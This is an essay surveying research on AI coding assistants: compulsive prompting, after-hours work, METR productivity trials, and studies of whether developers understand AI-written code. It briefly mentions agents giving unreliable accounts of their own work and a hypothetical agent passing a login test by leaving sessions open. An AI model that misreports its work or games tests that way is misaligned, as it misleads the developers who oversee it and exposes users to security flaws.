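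Working with the agent looks more like supervising a machine than gambling. The readings with the agent stayed near neutral, whereas one would expect a strong pull towards the task if it were as compelling as a slot machine. Only 5% of the readings were strongly tilted either way, compared with 21% for the chat assistant. Mental effort was higher with the agent, particularly while students wrote prompts and checked the running program.

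The result is only weak evidence against Thomas's view. The readings for students using the agent on their own projects came from three people, and 20 minutes in a laboratory may not resemble Ronacher's sleepless nights. The agent and the chat assistant also ran in different editors with different default models.

Developers report enjoying the work. *Good Vibrations?* (2025), a study of interviews and social media posts, identifies flow and joy as central to vibe coding. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 72% thought agents made coding more enjoyable. But people enjoy useful work too, so this isn't evidence of dark flow. The analogy may also apply to only some developers. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) argues that experienced developers usually keep control of their agents. Developers who read and test each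 change get the clear feedback that Thomas says vibe coding lacks.

### When another prompt is worth it

A tool can be compelling because its results are quick and uncertain, even if nobody designed it to be. Trying again can also be sensible. Suppose a developer could fix the login bug by hand in H minutes, and each prompt takes c minutes to write and check. Another attempt is worth making if its chance of success is greater than

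c / H

If a developer needs 30 minutes to fix a bug by hand and five minutes to try a prompt, a prompt saves time on average when its chance of working is above about 17%. Suppose the first prompt has a 40% chance of working, the second 25% and the third 10%. She should try two prompts and then fix the bug herself. A slot machine player, by contrast, gets back an average of 18.5 cents from each 20-cent spin, so she should expect to lose money even on the first spin.

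Prompting starts to look like gambling when the developer continues to prompt below the threshold. Schutz and colleagues cite a study in which vibe coders who relied more on AI repeated the same request until something worked. They may have done this compulsively, or because they had no other way to fix the problem. For someone who can't program, H is very large, so even a small chance of success may justify another prompt.

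Slot machine makers choose the payback rate and add the celebrations. Thomas writes that language models, like slot machines, are "explicitly engineered to maximize your psychological reaction", but she supports this only by saying that companies tune models to give answers people like. That is training for approval, and neither she nor Ronacher gives evidence that anyone designed a coding tool to be compulsive. The published training methods suggest the opposite, since Cursor penalises its agent for unnecessary steps and GitHub cut the number of suggestions it shows. Coding tools could still be designed to be compulsive, but the argument that they are currently rests on their resemblance to slot machines.

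A product can also keep people prompting in ways its maker probably didn't intend. Naz Avo, a startup founder interviewed for LeadDev's *The "just one more prompt" era is here* (2026), skipped sleep because he hadn't used up his daily limits and felt he was "leaving potential on the table". Vendors use these limits to ration computing, but he saw them as an allowance that would go to waste if he slept.

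Comparing a developer who writes prompts to a person pulling a lever is also becoming less accurate. *The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, June 2026) describes more and more people building software that gives an agent its next task and decides whether the agent has finished. A developer with such a system may still check it at 3am, but she no longer has to write each prompt.

### Nights and weekends

Multitudes, a company that analyses engineering work, studied more than 500 developers who used AI. According to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, the developers merged 27.2% more pull requests, and their commits (saved sets of changes) outside normal hours rose by 19.6%. If their total commits grew as fast as their pull requests, the share made outside normal hours fell slightly, though the developers could still have been working longer. Multitudes didn't prove that AI was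 the cause, and its chief executive, Lauren Peate, says interviews pointed to pressure to get more done.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used more detailed records, covering 802 developers at one software company over 28 months. The share of activity outside working hours rose from 7% to 11%, and developers were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1. These records may overstate the change, because someone who submits more pull requests will appear in them on more days, and an agent can keep working after its user has gone home.

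The largest dataset comes from ActivTrak, which makes workplace monitoring software, and covers 163,638 employees in all kinds of jobs, not just developers, from 2023 to 2025. ActivTrak attributed a 46% rise in productive hours on Saturdays and a 58% rise on Sundays to AI, according to LeadDev's *'Addictive' agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026). The article adds that changes in business and workplace culture may explain part of the rise.

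Some of the extra work seems to be voluntary. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley observed that employees at a US technology company took on more tasks, worked longer and sent prompts during lunch and meetings, even though the company didn't require them to use AI. Eren Celebi, an engineer at the advertising firm WPP, told LeadDev that nobody tells him to code late, but he can't get himself to leave the computer. Bhavin Sheth, a software founder, used to stop when he got stuck but now keeps going.

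Others feel they are in a race. A security architect called Chuck has 27 years' worth of ideas for better tools and stays up late building them, partly because he fears someone else will build them first. Employers that set minimum AI spending targets add to the pressure. In these cases, a less compelling assistant might not shorten the working day much.

The evidence on fatigue is mixed too. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) found that 31% of technical workers who used agents reported a higher mental load and 51% a lower one. The correlation between mental load and how much time people thought they had saved was only 0.11. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired". In the survey of 203 developers, half said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five kinds of supervision were very or extremely demanding. Agents can make each task easier and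 still exhaust a developer who supervises several at once.

### The trial that found a slowdown

Early studies suggested that AI made developers much faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, traces the most repeated figure, a 55% speed-up, to a single exercise in which 95 developers built a simple web server with or without Copilot. After these early studies, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested experienced developers on their own projects.

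*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

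Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were also wrong. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

Screen recordings showed that when the developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The projects were also hard for AI to help with, because they averaged more than a million lines of code and had high standards, and the developers already knew them well.

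The trial doesn't explain why developers misjudged their speed, as Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* AI may have made the work less tiring, leading them to mistake ease for speed. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor, but Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this explanation unclear.

The slowdown found in the trial no longer applies. Agents in late 2026 are far stronger than the tools it tested, and they often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

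### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a new trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 others, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI reduced completion times by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both included zero.

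METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers didn't want to risk having to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed kept some tasks out of the study. One left out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept that risk.

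An invented example shows how this can bias the result. A developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, so the true average saving is 27%. If she keeps those four out of the trial, the researchers measure 5%. If she keeps out only two of the four, they measure about 19%.

The trial would therefore underestimate the benefit of AI if developers know which tasks it speeds up. There is some reason to doubt that they do, since developers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI saved them time at all, although a difference between two hours and 20 would be hard to misjudge. The bias could also be smaller if developers withheld tasks because they disliked doing them by hand. METR still thinks that its estimates are probably too low, and that AI sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year before.

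Agents also made task times harder to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and struggled to say how long each task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

### Twice as many pull requests

He and colleagues studied a company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company put no limit on AI use. By April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

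AI didn't necessarily cause all of this. The researchers (He et al.) compared developers' output with their own earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same month, and estimated that AI accounted for a 46% increase at the level of use reached by April. Two other methods gave average gains after adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods underestimate a benefit that grows with experience, but the size of the gain remains uncertain.

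The developers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes per developer at least doubled. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits METR's earlier finding that AI helped least when developers knew a large, mature project well.

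More code also meant more to review. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, which is mildly reassuring, though that measure misses many bugs. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer each month, while pull requests rose only by a factor of about 1.7, so the company was spending far more on AI for each pull request.

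Other evidence is less favourable. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the results of randomised workplace experiments have ranged from no significant change in merged pull requests to a significant rise. A merged pull request also doesn't show that anyone needed the new feature.

### Three times the speed, twice the value

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent felt three times as fast with AI, but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question.

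Both answers can be right. Suppose a developer does in 40 hours what would have taken her 120 by hand, so she is three times as fast. Half of that work is tools and dashboards she wouldn't otherwise have built, and that half is only a fifth as valuable as the same amount of her usual work. She has produced the equivalent of 72 hours of her usual work (60 + 12), which makes her 1.8 times as productive. Ronacher's unused tools would have counted towards his speed but added almost nothing to the value of his work.

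Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Records of AI use can also overstate the gain. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts of seven employees' work with Claude Code that they finished the recorded tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster. It treats this as a rough upper limit on their real gain, because people give agents the tasks they do well.

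The speedups people report have since grown much larger. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR called these answers very weak evidence and estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. That is still a large acceleration, but when one person codes faster, the whole company doesn't speed up by the same amount.

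As far as METR knows, its 2025 trial is the only one to have compared developers' own estimates with measured results for the same people and the same outcome. That comparison is the part of the trial that still matters, because the developers got the direction of the effect wrong even after using the tools for hours on work they knew well. Developers today may be right that AI makes them faster, but feeling faster is poor evidence of it, and even poorer evidence of how much faster they are.

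### Dependence or real value?

Developers' refusal to work without AI could mean that they have come to depend on it or that it is very useful. The Next Web favours the first explanation, arguing that developers have come to depend on AI faster than evidence has emerged that it helps them. One participant in METR's second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. His comparison fits both explanations, because the walk feels worse to someone used to the car and the car is also faster.

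If developers refuse to work without AI because it is valuable, they should be most reluctant to give it up for tasks where it saves the most time. The developer who withheld the 20-hour tasks fits this pattern. Many people also use agents for work they couldn't have done otherwise. Of 44 people in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, only one said the work would have happened anyway, but more slowly. A developer in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) described using AI to understand a project's background quickly instead of spending days on documents and meetings.

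Signs of dependence would be use that people regret or that doesn't help their work. Avo eventually made himself close his laptop at 6pm and found that his work improved, which suggests that he had been getting little done late at night. Ronacher's two months fit this pattern. Both men were free to stop but continued until they or their friends noticed the problem.

As of late 2026, most professional developers probably keep prompting because AI helps them rather than because they depend on it, given how much agents can now do and the rise in output that He and colleagues measured. Dependence seems to describe a smaller group, or a phase that some enthusiasts go through. The two can be hard to tell apart, because if a developer loses the ability to fix bugs unaided, AI will appear to save her more time even though she is no faster with it than before.

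Surveys have not settled the question. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate the salaries and some people offered more than they earned. It suggests making the choice real by taking away some people's access for a month. It would also like to ask employers what they would pay, since employers receive most of the value of any extra work.

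## Do developers understand the code that assistants write for them?

A developer can finish more work with a coding assistant and still be unable to explain the code. The usual measures wouldn't reveal this, because people can like, accept and keep code they don't understand. Poor understanding may also increase use, since a developer who can't follow an earlier fix has to go back to the assistant when that fix breaks. A developer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) says about bugs in generated code that "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it".

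*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and discussions by people who build software. It defines cognitive debt as the gap between what a team understands and what its work requires. The review found that this gap can go unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass, then surface when someone has to change or explain the code. Its sources were written by people who chose to discuss the problem, so it can't show how common the problem is. Experiments give a better idea of how large the gap can be.

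### Learning a new library with AI

In January 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on whether AI helps or hinders developers who are learning something new. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people through a crowd-work platform. All had used Python for more than a year, and none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

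The researchers randomly assigned 26 people to work with an AI assistant and 26 to work without one. Everyone could use written instructions and web search. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that kept printing while other functions ran, and code that retrieved records and handled missing ones. The assistant was a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could see each person's code and write a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on concepts, code reading and debugging. They knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers had told them to work as fast as they could.

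The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Everyone in that group completed the second task, while four people in the other group ran out of time. But the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz.

Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, but they mean percentage points. Anthropic's summary gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, so the AI group scored about 25% lower in relative terms. The gap may be as small as 15 percentage points, because 4.15 out of 27 is 15.4%, and a chart in the summary shows an average of about 65% without AI.

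People who worked without AI outscored those who used it by the widest margin on the quiz's debugging questions. The median person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median person with AI. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught people how to debug. This is plausible because some of the errors involved the same concepts as the quiz, which covered Trio, the Python library used in the tasks, but the experiment didn't test this explanation separately.

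### Six ways to use the same assistant

The researchers also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members into six patterns of use.

| What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
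| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who worked without AI, while the 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. The people in the bottom row sent between 5 and 15 queries each, took the longest and learned the least. If success were measured by turns or minutes, their sessions would have looked like some of the most successful.

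These patterns don't prove that asking for explanations protects learning, because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who grasped Trio quickly may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. The groups are also tiny. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores, which suggests that thinking about the code matters more than typing it.

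Tom Smykowski, a commentator quoted by InfoQ (2026), objected that the experiment measured how people learn new things, not how AI affects programmers in general. He is right about its scope, because participants took the quiz minutes after first using the library. The results can't show what they would have learned over months or how well they would have understood code in a familiar language.

Experiments outside programming have had mixed results, but several show a similar pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that in Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains in unaided test scores were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. People who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it. A set of trials with 1,222 participants found that using AI harmed later unaided performance, mostly among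 people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

### Students who couldn't recognise their own code

Coding agents leave people with less code to write than chatbots do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects their understanding of the code by asking 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The other half used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general help, with snippets of at most five lines. Both assistants ran on GPT-4.1.

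The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements. The students then answered questions about their own code without being able to look back at it.

| Question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

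Guessing on the second question would give the right answer half the time, so the agent group could barely recognise their own code. But they did about as well as the chatbot group at predicting the effects of a change, which is arguably more useful than remembering names. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that people can learn how a website behaves without knowing its code.

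Next, all the students had 20 minutes to add features to their game with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. In the researchers' statistical model, the agent group's better starting code raised their scores by about 18 percentage points, and their weaker understanding of that code lowered them by about 20. These are estimates, because the researchers didn't randomly vary how well people understood their code. The results suggest that an agent can leave someone with a better program that they are less able to extend.

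The agent group reported understanding their code less well, and they were generally right. They still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use. A company that trained its model on their approval would therefore have favoured the tool that left them understanding less. The size of the gap could be quite different for professionals with current tools, because the experiment used one small game and a model from 2025. It also had no group working entirely without AI.

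### Ten minutes saved, half a minute lost

Finding bugs is a more practical test of understanding than remembering names. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers each write one short Java program by hand and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted four errors in each program and five in a program the participant had never seen, and asked participants to find them all without AI.

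| Code | Time to write | Errors found | Time spent looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24 min 41 s | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 14 min 31 s | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | – | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People understood code they had written with AI less well than code they had written alone, but much better than a stranger's code. The chatbot saved them about ten minutes of writing, but searching the program took them 30 seconds longer, so a developer would have to search it about 20 times to lose the time saved. People also missed 20% of the errors in the AI-assisted code, compared with 11.5% in their own, so whether using the chatbot is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed bug would do.

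These programs were only one method long, and people looked for the errors soon after writing the code. They said they found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering what they had written, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. After six months they would probably remember much less of either, so the gap could narrow. It could also grow in a large system, where knowing why each part exists matters more.

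People who copied more of the task description into their prompts and kept more of the generated code took longer to find each error. Ten participants said they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One said, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

### What people do while an agent works

Developers who use agents can also stop following the work before it is finished. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed four engineers at a software company in the Philippines as they used an agent called Cline to write a script for copying data between spreadsheets. The engineers' cognitive engagement was highest while they planned the work with Cline. It fell once the agent began producing code and long progress reports, and two of them looked away from the laptop. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained,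 and only two could explain what the first one did.

Four people doing one task can't establish how developers usually behave, and forgetting the number of functions isn't much of a failure if the spreadsheets are right. But the engineers mostly checked the output and ignored the code, so they would probably have missed a fault that didn't affect those particular files.

In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an existing web application they didn't know. They worked faster and passed more tests with GitHub Copilot, but did no better on questions about the application than without it. Compared with the students who understood the application least, those who understood it best went back 4.7 times as often to inspect code they had just written. Everyone worked without Copilot first, so practice or tiredness could have affected their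 results with it.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) observed ten experienced developers using Copilot's agent. For eight of them, success on the task matched how well they could explain their solution. Of the other two, one passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the code, and one explained it well but passed few tests. The groups that most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time testing it themselves.

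### Does understanding recover with experience?

Experience seems to help people understand code, but there is little evidence that it stops AI use from reducing their understanding. In Anthropic's experiment, people without AI scored higher on average at every level of coding experience. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who knew more about web development understood their code better whichever tool they used. Novices with an agent submitted programs as accurate as the experts' but understood them less well.

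Practice with AI may not help in the same way. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people took about 35% longer to find an error in their AI-assisted code for each extra point they gave themselves, on a five-point scale, for proficiency with language models. Perhaps frequent users had learned to trust the model and read less. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the result could easily be a fluke. They also cite an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues, with 21 people, that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI.

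Doing well with an assistant doesn't show that a person is improving. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. They did better with the AI than they did without it afterwards. In the final round, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute and the others solved 3.86, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

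These experiments lasted hours at most. Finding out whether understanding recovers would require testing the same developers over months, on projects they have to maintain. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the effect fades as engineers become more fluent.

### Compilers, libraries and code that nobody has read

Developers already depend on much software they don't understand. Few could explain how their compiler turns a program into machine instructions, and most have never read the libraries they use. Tavantzis and colleagues accept this as a precedent for code written by assistants. They say the danger is understanding too little for the work at hand, and that a gap in one person's knowledge needn't matter if a colleague can fill it.

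Many people only want a program that works. If the owner of the online shop needs to rename 300 product photos, she can run a script and check the folder to see whether it worked. An assistant that made her learn about loops would waste her time and might raise its engagement figures by doing so. One student in Balepur and colleagues' experiment questioned the point of learning to write code when AI could do it.

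AI-written code isn't necessarily hard to read. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) examined 5,027 Python files from agents' pull requests. More than 90% of the language features in them were basic, and the mix was broadly similar to that in human-written code. But a program made of simple statements can still be confusing, so this doesn't show that developers understand the code as a whole.

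The comparison with libraries works less well for code that exists in only one project. Thousands of developers may use a popular library, and its maintainers can explain it and fix its bugs. If an agent writes the shop's login code and the developer never reads it, there may be nobody who understands it.

A developer who relies on an agent doesn't need to know every line of the code, but she does need some way to tell when the agent is wrong, such as thorough tests, a competent reviewer or enough understanding of her own. Agents have become so capable that there is a strong case for relying on them to explain and repair the code whenever necessary. But the developer then has to trust the agent's account of its own work, which Yang and colleagues found is often unreliable.

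### When is it worth understanding the code?

Whether it is worth a developer's time to understand the assistant's code depends partly on how likely she is to change it later. If understanding the login fix takes her ten minutes now and would save her an hour when changing the code, it saves time on average if the chance that she will have to change it is above 10/60, or about 17%. The chance is probably higher than that if she maintains the shop for years, but it is close to zero for a script she runs once.

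This calculation leaves out some good reasons to understand code. A student may have taken on the task to learn, so a finished program that she can't explain defeats the purpose. A security flaw may cause harm before anyone notices it. If an agent fixes the login test by keeping customers logged in for an extra day, the shop works normally until a stranger uses an account left open on a shared computer. The developer is still responsible for the code even though she didn't write it, and she may have to explain to her employer or the customer what went wrong.

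Many developers seem to make similar distinctions. Of the 33 people Oertel and colleagues interviewed, 11 were more comfortable giving AI work that was simple, easy to check or not critical. Seven avoided using AI to write code for hobby projects or when learning something new. But people can't always tell in advance which code will matter, and a script meant for one afternoon may still be running a shop's stock system three years later.

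### Learning modes and whether they work

Some assistants have optional modes meant to help people understand the code. Anthropic offers two in Claude Code. In the Explanatory style, Claude does the task as usual and adds short notes explaining its choices. The Learning style also leaves some of the code for the user to write. When Claude reaches a real design decision, it marks the place in the file, explains what the user should consider and waits. For the login bug, it might set up the test and leave the developer to write the code that compares the two times.

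Neither style is on by default, and probably few people select one, since people rarely change defaults. Both styles also use more tokens, and the Learning style adds turns, although the user spends those turns writing code. Leaving the styles off is a reasonable default for someone with a release due in a few hours, but a developer who would benefit from more explanation won't get it unless she asks for it or knows about the setting.

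Chatbots have similar features, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode and Gemini's Guided Learning, which give hints and ask questions instead of going straight to the answer. In October 2025, *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* noted that researchers had yet to evaluate such modes systematically in live classrooms. Anthropic pointed to learning modes when it published its experiment on Trio, but nobody in that experiment used one.

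Some indirect evidence suggests that withholding the answer helps people learn. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) compared different kinds of AI help in two experiments, with 221 and 270 people. In both, people who got an explanation without the AI's answer learned more than those who got only minimal feedback on their own answers. The tasks didn't involve programming, and neither experiment tested current products.

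Explanations may not be enough to help developers understand the code. The agent in Balepur and colleagues' experiment summarised its work and showed its edits for review, yet its users understood less than the chatbot group. The six who asked it to explain the code averaged 64% on the questions, about the same as the 25 who copied the task's requirements into their prompts (65%). Those who accepted edits file by file scored 78%, and those who sent another prompt and let the edits through automatically scored 62%. But the file-by-file group had also done better on a quiz before they started.

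Other designs try to involve the developer earlier. Cline shows a plan before it edits anything, and the four engineers studied by Catalan and colleagues paid the most attention at this stage. It may therefore be a good time to ask a developer about an important design choice, though reading the plan didn't give these engineers a good understanding of the code. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) presents an agent-built project as a graph. Oertel and colleagues report from an experiment with 16 people that this could shift their understanding towards how the parts of a project relate to one another.

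*Learning, Not Just Coding* (Sapoglu and Mohamed, 2026) describes VibeLearner, an assistant that can refuse to give beginners a complete fix. If a loop runs past the end of a list, for example, VibeLearner asks the learner to work out the loop's value on the final pass. It kept to this approach when tested on five common programming mistakes, but the learners were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would learn more. Sapoglu and Mohamed warn that such restrictive help could frustrate people and discourage them from using the tool.

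*An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026) reports an experiment in which high-school students did more active thinking when the AI tutored them than when it solved problems for them, but also showed more signs of stress. This suggests that developers are right to worry about not understanding the code that assistants write for them.
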